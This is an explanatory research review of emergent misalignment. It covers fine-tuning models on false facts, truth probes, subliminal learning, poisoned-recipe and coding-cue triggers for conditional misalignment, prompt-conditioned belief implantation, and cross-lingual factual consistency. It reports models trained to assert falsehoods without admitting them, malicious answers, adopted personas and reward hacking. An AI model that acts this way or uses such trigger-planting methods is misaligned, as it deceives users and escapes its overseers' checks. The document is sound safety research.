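Few developers would train a model on thousands of absurd answers, but many update single facts. For a second experiment, the researchers started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly represented as true, including the result of the Brexit referendum and Germany's legalisation of cannabis. They dropped the other eight because these concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had no old belief to contradict.

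For each fact, the researchers wrote 120 questions that didn't assume either version. Some Brexit questions ask about the referendum directly, while another asks for help planning a weekend in Paris from London. To produce the false answers, they told the model to answer questions on that one topic incorrectly, always based on a stated falsehood, and never to acknowledge that it was false. For Brexit, the falsehood was that Remain had won by 52% to 48%. A second model removed any answer that hinted at the truth, and the researchers again deleted the instruction before fine-tuning.

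They then used a truth probe to measure the surviving belief, which is how strongly the probe still ranks the original fact above the false one:

$$B = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the average probe scores for statements of the true and false versions, and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. If the averages were 0.9 and 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.4, the surviving belief would be 1.5. A value of zero means the two averages are equal, and a negative value means the false version's average is higher.

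Every fine-tuned model asserted its false fact in free answers, so the models differed mainly in how much of the old belief survived. Models that kept more of the old belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few facts. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.85 to 0.99 for Betley and about 0.3 to 0.9 for AISI.

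The exception was the model trained on a false claim about Pluto, which was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. The correlation of 0.96 excludes it. The researchers don't explain why. One exception in 12 doesn't disprove the pattern, but it shows that a model can become misaligned for a reason this measure doesn't capture.

It is also unclear what the probe measures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that many lie-detection probes strongly track other things, such as whether an answer follows instructions or how likely the model is to produce it. A high surviving belief could therefore mean only that the model still assigns the false statement a low probability. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related problem. If researchers train a probe only where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, they can't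 tell from that data whether the probe learned to detect the true answer or the answer the task calls for.

### The same falsehood in a coherent world

The researchers then produced a second set of false answers to the same kinds of question without telling the model to be wrong. They described a world in which the false version had happened, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this version to be true. They also deleted this description before fine-tuning. The two sets of answers were of similar length and asserted the same false facts.

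The coherent version did less harm for all 12 facts on the Betley questions and for 11 of the 12 on the AISI questions, where the two versions were level for a fact about mitochondria. The gap on the Betley questions was widest for the facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for some others, such as the writer Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. Screening the data before training did not predict which version would make a model more misaligned.

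Most models trained on the coherent version scored below zero on surviving belief, so by this measure they had adopted the false fact. This fits the researchers' account that harm comes from a conflict between what a model says and what it believes. It also resembles Slocum and colleagues' finding that documents describing a false world in detail can implant a claim deeply.

But surviving belief can't explain the whole difference between the two versions, because the origin of the answers also mattered. At the same level of surviving belief, models trained on the coherent version were less misaligned, and their misalignment rose more slowly as surviving belief increased.

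The two experiments are also in tension. Among the single-fact models, the probe separated truth from falsehood best in the most misaligned ones. In the five-level experiment, the most misaligned models had learned the answers that were most wrong, and the probe was particularly poor at separating these from the truth. Only the multiple-choice answers suggest that those models still preferred the truth.

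One possible reason is that misalignment affects the probe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained separate truth probes on an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and on an emergently misaligned one. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was about 0.58, compared with about 0.97 after training on role-play. A probe trained on the original model might work less well as misalignment increases, which could explain the readings at high levels of wrongness. It can't easily explain the single-fact result, because a weaker probe would tend to shrink the measured gap in the most misaligned models, which had the largest gaps.

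### A learned liar

If the training taught the model to play a dishonest character, the old belief would survive, because a liar knows the truth. The model would also become misaligned, because a liar may deceive or manipulate people on other subjects. The measures of retained belief and misalignment would then rise together without either causing the other.

A model could learn to play a liar in two ways. The answers might contain traces of the instruction to lie, even after the researchers deleted it. Or the model might infer from the falsehoods that the assistant is lying, because an assistant that confidently says the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico probably isn't trying to tell the truth. The second possibility is close to Betley and colleagues' suggestion about apparent intent.

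There is good evidence that text can carry a hidden trait from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. They removed incorrect answers and anything that looked misaligned, then trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 8% of the copy's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with under 1% for copies trained on reasoning from well-behaved models. This effect, called subliminal learning, requires the two models to have the same or a closely matched starting point. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' method meets this condition because each model learned from answers it had written.

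Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism. They gave a model a prompt such as "You love cats", had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy on the numbers without the prompt. The prompt shifts the writer's activations by an average amount

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

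where $h$ is the activation and $x$ is a request for numbers. Training shifted the copy's activations in a similar direction, although the copy never saw the prompt. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the learned preference. An instruction to lie might leave its mark in the same way, but Blank and colleagues studied preferences such as a love of cats and not dishonesty.

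*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports subliminal learning only with low-rank training and argues that it depends on this method. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only low-rank training, so repeating their experiment with full fine-tuning would be a useful first check. If the misalignment disappeared even though the model had learned the false answers equally well, hidden traces in the training data would be a likely cause.

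### Evidence against traces of the instruction

Emergent misalignment can arise without hidden traces of an instruction to lie. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in several subjects. The model became misaligned even though it received only a score for each answer and no text from a model told to lie. A dishonest character might still be necessary, since the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to personas such as a "bad boy".

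Dubiński and colleagues collected false trivia answers from five models that had been told to lie, and used them to train two of those models. When they left the instruction to lie out of training but included it in the test, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18 to 25% of the time. The rate declined only mildly as the training answers became less like the model's own. Hidden signals that depend on a shared starting point should have faded much more, but visible signs of lying could have survived because all five models had received the same kind of instruction.

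In the coherent version of the single-fact data, the model that wrote the answers had no instruction to be wrong. Misalignment was still higher for facts where more of the trained model's original belief survived, with a correlation of 0.80 excluding Pluto. This is probably the best evidence for the researchers' own account. It doesn't rule out that the trained model infers from the falsehoods themselves that their author is a liar, because a model that still disbelieves a story has more reason to think its author is lying.

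### Evidence about dishonesty itself

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also measured personality traits with persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. As the training answers became more wrong, the fine-tuned models moved further towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism on neutral questions. This is the pattern expected of a model that has learned to lie, although the researchers point out that it also fits a model that states things it doesn't believe.

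The traits in the training data fit the rival explanation less well. For seven of the facts, the researchers used the original model's activations to compare the two false versions. The instructed answers looked clearly more dishonest on only four. The mitochondria fact was not among them, though it had one of the widest gaps in misalignment. Sycophancy was the only trait clearly higher in the instructed answers on all seven, and the researchers acknowledge that this may only reflect the instruction to assert a claim without qualification. A persona vector may also miss the kind of trace subliminal learning depends on.

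Steering a misaligned model towards honesty tests more directly whether it asserts what it represents as false. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 70B model trained on risky financial advice, which gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Shifting its activations towards honesty lowered this to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The model still gave some misaligned answers even though its score on an honesty test rose above the original model's, so dishonesty seems to explain only some of the misalignment. The result may not carry over to models trained on harmless falsehoods.

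Asking the models about their character would not settle the matter either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko found that some emergently misaligned models describe themselves as aligned while giving harmful answers. A dishonest character might do this, but so might a model with no consistent character.

There is also some evidence that disbelief alone isn't enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mathematics solutions containing people's natural mistakes. The model presumably disbelieved many of them, but fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned once the researchers excluded versions that had become incoherent. An internal feature linked to toxic characters was active in the models trained on deliberately bad advice but not very active here. This favours the explanation that misalignment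 comes from a learned character, since honest mistakes don't imply that the writer is dishonest. The comparison is weak, though, because ordinary mistakes may be mild, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' mildest mathematics errors led to only 4% misalignment. Excluding incoherent models also meant stopping the training early.

Dubiński and colleagues found that leaving the instruction to lie in the training data largely prevented misalignment on ordinary questions. Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend had a similar protective effect on belief. Both explanations predict Dubiński and colleagues' result, so it doesn't favour either one.

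### Changing the writer and the reader separately

In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, the way the answers were written and the trained model's belief changed together. They used only Qwen and Gemma models and did not test synthetic document fine-tuning, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A better experiment would vary the belief of the model that writes the answers separately from that of the model trained on them.

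Researchers could use synthetic documents to implant a false claim in one copy of a model, and check that this had not made the copy misaligned. That copy could write false answers sincerely, while an unaltered copy wrote false answers because it was instructed to lie. The researchers would then use each set of answers to train two more copies, one that already believed the claim and one that didn't.

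| Writer of the answers | Trained model's belief beforehand | Prediction if inner conflict causes harm | Prediction if traces of lying cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie | True version | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Told to lie | False version | Not misaligned | Misaligned |
| Sincerely mistaken | True version | Misaligned while the old belief survives | Not misaligned |
| Sincerely mistaken | False version | Not misaligned | Not misaligned |

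The two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. The answers should be short and closely matched, because a detailed story could change what the disbelieving model believes and so remove the conflict. The existing coherent dataset can't replace the third row, because most of the models trained on it came to believe the false version.

This design still can't distinguish inner conflict from the model inferring a lying character from the falsehoods, since both depend on the trained model disbelieving the claim. To separate them, researchers could adapt a method from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). That study found a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, that carried broad misalignment across four unrelated subjects. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them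 to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

Researchers could block the corresponding directions for dishonesty while training a model on one false fact. They would need to confirm that the model still asserted the falsehood and, using a probe that doesn't rely on the blocked directions, that it still represented the claim as false. If the model then behaved well on other subjects, a mismatch between what it says and what it represents as true would not be enough to cause harm. If it still became misaligned, the inner-conflict explanation would be much stronger.

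## Behaviour and belief that switch with context

Fine-tuning data can contain conflicting premises, each in its own kind of text. A model can lower its loss by using the context to choose between them, and models trained on such data learn to switch. However, the cue they learn is often broader than the one in the data, and some narrow training changes a model's behaviour in all contexts.

### Poisoned fish recipes

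Dubiński and colleagues used recipes to produce conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. They had a language model write poisonous recipes for dishes with fish or seafood, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves, and safe recipes for all other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

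For the test, they paired each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions with a sea-themed version. The table shows how often GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers to the questions in three of these pairs.

| Subject | Ordinary version | Sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck, or doing so in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| Being bored on a road trip, or on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
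| Historical guests for a dinner party, or for a seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

In this dataset, whether a dish contains fish fully determines whether its recipe is poisonous, and learning this saves 0.72 bits per recipe. A rule that applied only to recipes would save just as much, but it wouldn't explain a malicious reply to a user who says they are bored on a fishing trip. The model seems to have learned both a helpful assistant and a malicious one, with fish and the sea as the signal for the malicious one.

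The separation is incomplete. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share of poison, but the appendix shows some at higher shares, and GPT-4.1 gave some even at 10%. The experiment also has no version in which fish and poison are unrelated, so we can't tell how much of the good behaviour on ordinary questions depends on the cue and how much on the safe recipes alone.

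### Insecure code among ordinary chats

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment with helpful chats, which had almost nothing in common with it. They then asked the eight questions, which had nothing to do with programming, once with no system prompt and again with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

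| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% made little difference in either column. This suggests that the model learned separate behaviours for coding and chat. The coding examples always contain insecure code, however many chats are in the training data, so a model that matches frequencies within each context should behave the same at both shares. If the model had learned a single blended tendency, its ordinary answers would have been much worse at 90%.

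Not every question fits this account. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares. The researchers trained six models at each of three key shares to check that this wasn't noise, but they have no explanation for it.

Dubiński and colleagues think that fine-tuning on insecure code lowers the loss both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies that depend on features such as a code template. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code shows both effects. Its answers are misaligned 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompt resembles the training data. Mixing chats into the training data penalises the general shift, because a malicious assistant would predict helpful answers badly. It doesn't penalise the tendency tied to code, because the chats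 contain no templates.

The cue is a loose resemblance to code. Misalignment also rose when the researchers placed the questions inside the source code of a web application, and rose less when they only added that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

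### What later benign training changes

A developer who discovers that a model is misaligned may train it further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chats. After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were misaligned. That is about ten answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 samples each, three training runs), compared with none from the original model.

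The researchers emphasise that some conditional misalignment survived, which matters to a developer who tests only ordinary questions. But the chats removed nearly all of it, and they were far more effective when used after the insecure code than when mixed with it. The original insecure code dataset has 6,000 examples, so insecure code makes up about 38% of the data across the two stages. Under the same prompt, over 22% of answers were still misaligned after training on mixtures with either a smaller or a larger share of insecure code.

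The training loss may explain why mixing the data keeps the two behaviours separate. In a mixture, coding examples appear throughout training and continue to reward the bad behaviour in coding contexts. Once training moves on to chats alone, nothing rewards the switch between behaviours, and the helpful behaviour can spread into coding contexts. The result is therefore evidence of spread as well as separation. The spread isn't complete in every model, since DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt after about 43,000 chats.

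Superficial features of the data can distort such results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed enough to undo emergent misalignment. When lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Chats and code differ in length and many other ways, so a model may use any of these differences as its cue.

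### Cues that reach too far

Some developers try to create a switch deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add to each bad training example an instruction that makes the bad behaviour appropriate, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model should behave badly only when given the instruction, but tests by Dubiński and colleagues show that much else may also trigger the behaviour.

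One dataset contained 90 harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, all in an unusual format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt used that format. The researchers then trained new copies with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with this one. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which uses most of the same words but has the opposite meaning. The edited models that completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" made a similar mistake.

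A different instruction, which asked for the response that a well-known 20th-century person might have given to a personal question, produced a much narrower switch. The Hitler persona returned only with this instruction or a close paraphrase, and deleting "well-known" was enough to prevent it. The biographical data was the same for both instructions, so the range of prompts that trigger a persona can depend heavily on how the cue is worded. It also depends on chance, because copies that differed only in their random seed ranged from 0% to 90% on one related prompt.

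An innocent explanation in the training data can also become a cue for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment of training models on insecure code requested for teaching, but framed the test questions as classroom material. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Some models' behaviour switches less with context when they are trained on answers they wrote themselves. GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers alongside an instruction to give them. Under that instruction, it was then misaligned in 11.6% of answers if it had written the false answers itself, and in 21.6% if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training data also seems to help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment fell from 18.4% to 3.1% with the reasoning included, and to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning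 and kept only the answers that followed it. They attribute the drop to 3.1% to reasoning that explains why a false answer is appropriate, but the 6.3% result shows that most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps a difference in the answers themselves.

### Whether belief switches along with behaviour

These experiments measure behaviour, and a model that gives dangerous advice in one context may still represent it as dangerous. An older study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), looked for this kind of split. It fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. One such rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 14 makes 47. The study used 12 sets of questions and eight models with up to 12 billion parameters.

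They then trained truth probes using only Alice's prompts. The correct answer and the model's answer are the same on those prompts, so a probe could learn to detect either one. Testing the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two answers differ, shows which one they learned. In the middle layers, probes usually still indicated the correct answer while the model gave the wrong one. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output instead.

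Mallen and colleagues score a probe by how much of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts it closes:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In the hardest test, the probe was trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

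These models seem to have a single representation of what is true, and the name seems to change only how they use it. This result addresses Smith and colleagues' concern that a trigger could change the belief itself, because the researchers applied their probes with the trigger present.

However, a model can easily maintain a single belief in this case. Many of the prompts ask what Bob thinks, for instance whether he thinks a city is a capital, and a model can report another person's mistake without contradicting itself. The fine-tuning also helped preserve the correct answers by teaching them under Alice's name. A model trained only on 450°F gets no such help in preserving 350°F.

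### A tag that supplies the belief

Sutradhar and Roger tried to make belief itself depend on the prompt. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for each set of false claims. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains one model to believe whatever claim appears in a special tag in its system prompt:

1. Generate about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, with up to 500 documents for each that take it for granted.
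2. Place each fact in the tag before its own documents, and compute the loss on the documents alone.
3. Include some documents about true facts, so that the tag doesn't become a sign of falsehood.
4. Add ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, using the original model's answers.
5. Test the model with a fact in the tag that it has never trained on.

Slocum and colleagues also put a tag before their documents, but they used the same tag for every document, and models still used the planted claims elsewhere. Here the tag contains the claim itself, so the model can predict much of the document from the tag without storing the claim in its weights. Training can instead teach the model to write as though any such tag were true.

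The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unseen facts, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts added about 0.1 on average.

Part of this rise may be a change in whether the model mentions its source. In a separate test, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of responses did so without citing the prompt. The distinction matters more for Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it acted on about 90% of them, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. It mostly treated the tag as an instruction.

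The unseen facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. After training on 100 facts, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was about 0.16 on false claims from two public datasets, compared with 0.54 on the researchers' own facts. After training on 4,000, the rates were about 0.6 and 0.76.

These beliefs are also easier to dislodge than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, the user asks about the fact, says that reliable sources contradict it, and then says that authoritative references state the opposite. The model still asserted the false fact at the end of 47% of these conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained by ordinary SDF on the single fact still asserted it more often. They also did better on questions that assume the true version, for every class of claim. They had trained on 10,000 documents about that one fact, which may give them more material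 for defending it than one sentence in a prompt does.

Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 55%. It rewarded responses that used the fact without mentioning the tag, even in the model's reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger point out that this trains directly on their main measure of belief, so the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag.

### Reading doubt with the Jacobian lens

Behaviour alone can't show whether the model believes the tag or goes along with it, so Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of doubt in its activations. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that first estimates what the remaining layers would do. If $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $h_L$ the one after the last layer, it fits a matrix

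$$J_l \approx \frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_l}$$

whose entries describe how much each number in the final activation changes when a number in the earlier one does. The decoded prediction is then

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output. The true effect of the later layers varies from text to text, so a single matrix can only approximate it.

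The falsity readout counts how many of the ten most probable decoded tokens are words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", or their Chinese equivalents, which Qwen models often use internally. The table shows its average over the middle layers of Qwen3-8B just after the model has read a fact in the tag.

| Model and fact | Falsity readout |
|---|---|
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
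| Ordinary SDF model, the false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF model, other false facts | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned model, true fact | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned model, false fact | 0.013 |

By this measure, the prompt-conditioned model registers a tagged falsehood no differently from a tagged truth. A further comparison placed simple false statements in the system prompt, with or without the tag. The original model's readout was 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without. In the trained models it was at most 0.01 with the tag and between 0.31 and 0.34 without. After training, doubt depended on the tag, but it also fell by about 80% for untagged statements, apparently because training the models to trust one part of the prompt made them less suspicious of the rest.

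Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, which counts against the possibility that fine-tuning had changed the activations so that the original lens no longer worked. A harder problem is that the lens detects words the model may be preparing to use. A model that isn't going to object is unlikely to prepare the word "false", whatever it believes. Before reinforcement learning, the readout also failed to predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would defend (correlation 0.03). Afterwards the correlation was −0.37, in the expected direction. The readout is therefore better evidence of a difference between models than of how firmly one model holds a particular fact.

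These results seem to conflict with those for Alice and Bob, where the truth stayed readable even when the model gave false answers. But the studies used different methods, and a truth probe might still find the true version in a model whose answers show no sign of doubt. Training a probe on untagged facts and applying it to tagged ones would make the results comparable.

### Training that spreads beyond its subject

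A model's behaviour does not always depend on an obvious cue in its fine-tuning data. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as though it were the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

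The model would have fit this training equally well if it had used old names for birds and stayed modern otherwise. A reader's comment on Schneier's post suggests why it didn't learn that rule. Pretraining includes many nineteenth-century speakers, but probably nobody who sounds nineteenth-century only when naming birds, so a general change of period is a simpler explanation of the data. The fish recipe training differs because it includes safe recipes, which are evidence against a general change. A dataset of old bird names would contain no such evidence.

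In the same study, a model switched goals in a way that its fine-tuning data never demonstrated. The researchers trained it on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in that film. It must have learned the link between the year and the character in pretraining. Fine-tuning on one consistent set of goals can therefore produce contradictory behaviour.

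Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account of that work, the two correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. This fits the bird-name results and doesn't conflict with the mixture results. Mixing in chats removes the loss advantage of a broad change, but once a cue brings out the malicious behaviour, it still extends to subjects unrelated to code.

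Harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning usually spreads to some questions more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 user questions and measured how close each was to the harmful training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. On this view, a coding prompt makes harmful answers to an unrelated question more likely by moving the question closer to the insecure code. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each model. Both choices strengthen the correlation, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

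### What keeps two lessons apart

The context in which training takes place affects how far a behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models, each on one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts. The behaviours included mentioning goblins and reward hacking. They define the narrowness of the result as

$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \bar{B}_{\text{other}}$$

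where $B_{\text{train}}$ is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt and $\bar{B}_{\text{other}}$ is its average rate under other prompts that don't ask for it.

Behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while those learned under more unusual prompts tended to stay confined to them. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their state without a system prompt. This distance correlated with how narrowly the behaviour was confined to its training prompt, at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that a default persona underlies all the others, so changing it changes them too.

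An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that distance matters. They first used ordinary web text to train Qwen3-4B to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it did with no prompt, then taught it reward hacking under the mentor prompt. The narrowness of the reward hacking fell from 18.5 percentage points to −0.1, so the behaviour was about as common elsewhere as under the mentor prompt.

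The most effective way to keep a behaviour in its context seems to be to train on other contexts as well. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's responses when there is no system prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their predictions differ for a request $x$. The table shows Qwen3-4B trained under the "helpful assistant" prompt.

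| Behaviour | Penalty | Rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Mentioning goblins | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Reward hacking | No | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Reward hacking | Yes | 74.2% | 10.7% |

The penalty applied to only one context, yet it kept the behaviour out of many others. Mixing in the original model's own responses worked about as well, and is very similar to adding helpful chats to insecure code. A small amount of such data can be enough; ordinary requests made up 5.6% of the examples in Sutradhar and Roger's data. When they trained on documents alone, leakage with no tag in the prompt measured 0.56 at the lowest learning rate and 0.77 at the highest.

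The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had its own effect. In another of their tests, three learning rates produced the same belief when the tag was present, but only the lowest left belief unchanged when it was absent. Some other settings seem to matter less. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for a given strength of an unsafe persona in its training domain, the rank of a low-rank adapter and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, barely changed how far the persona spread. But restricting training to later layers generally reduced the spread.

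Most of this evidence concerns behaviours, and conflicting facts may be harder to separate by context. The model in *Formality is Favored* tended towards the newspapers' version of a biography even when tested in the style of a novel, although its training data contained both versions. A model needs to learn only one rule for the whole dataset to switch between a helpful and a malicious assistant, but to switch between two sets of biographies it must also store two versions of every detail.

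## Released models: knowledge tied to a language, a format or a topic

In the previous experiments, researchers chose training data that would teach a model to switch answers. Models released for general use can also answer the same question differently when its language, format or topic changes, although in most cases nobody meant to teach them this. Much of this variation reflects missing knowledge rather than contradiction, since a model that can't recall a fact in Zulu doesn't necessarily believe the opposite in that language.

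### Facts that depend on the language

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives the example of a model that identified Dharan, a city in Nepal, correctly in Nepali but incorrectly in English. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests for this systematically, using questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. A model that can answer only in the article's language has probably tied the fact to that language. According to Howe and Wingate, leading models consistently fail to recall such facts in other languages when they answer without step-by-step reasoning. They also cite a 2024 study by Ifergan and colleagues of models with about 7 billion parameters. The number of facts those models knew in at least one language was over three times the number they knew in the average language.

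Some of that ratio may be luck, because a model that gets a question in many languages has many chances to answer correctly. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that answers also vary between runs in a single language, and vary more in languages with less training data. A fair test must therefore compare how often each answer appears in each language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) did this by sampling ten answers at each of two levels of randomness, and still found the four models it tested unstable across languages. But with only ten answers per language, the measured rates would differ by about 18 percentage points on average by chance, even if the model gave each of two answers half the time in both languages.

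A fact that a model fails to recall in one language may still be in its weights. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) recovered many such facts by having the model work through other languages, without changing its weights or giving it new information. The method also helped with facts that were present in the question's own language, so a missing link between languages does not explain every failure.

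A model's answers can differ between languages without being wrong. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that most tests count any such difference as a failure, although some advice should suit the place where people will use it. For example, the right emergency number to call depends on the country.

Models also differ greatly in how much their answers depend on the language of the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while a Mistral model did so on 50.0%. These questions asked for opinions, so the result may not apply to factual questions.

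### Edits that reach only one language

If researchers change a fact in one language and the change doesn't transfer to another, the model contradicts itself across languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, used an English edit to change Steve Jobs's employer from Apple to Microsoft in a model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the weight the model gave "Apple" when choosing between the two companies.

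| Language of the question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Vietnamese | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Hungarian | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Greek | 0.99 | 0.97 |

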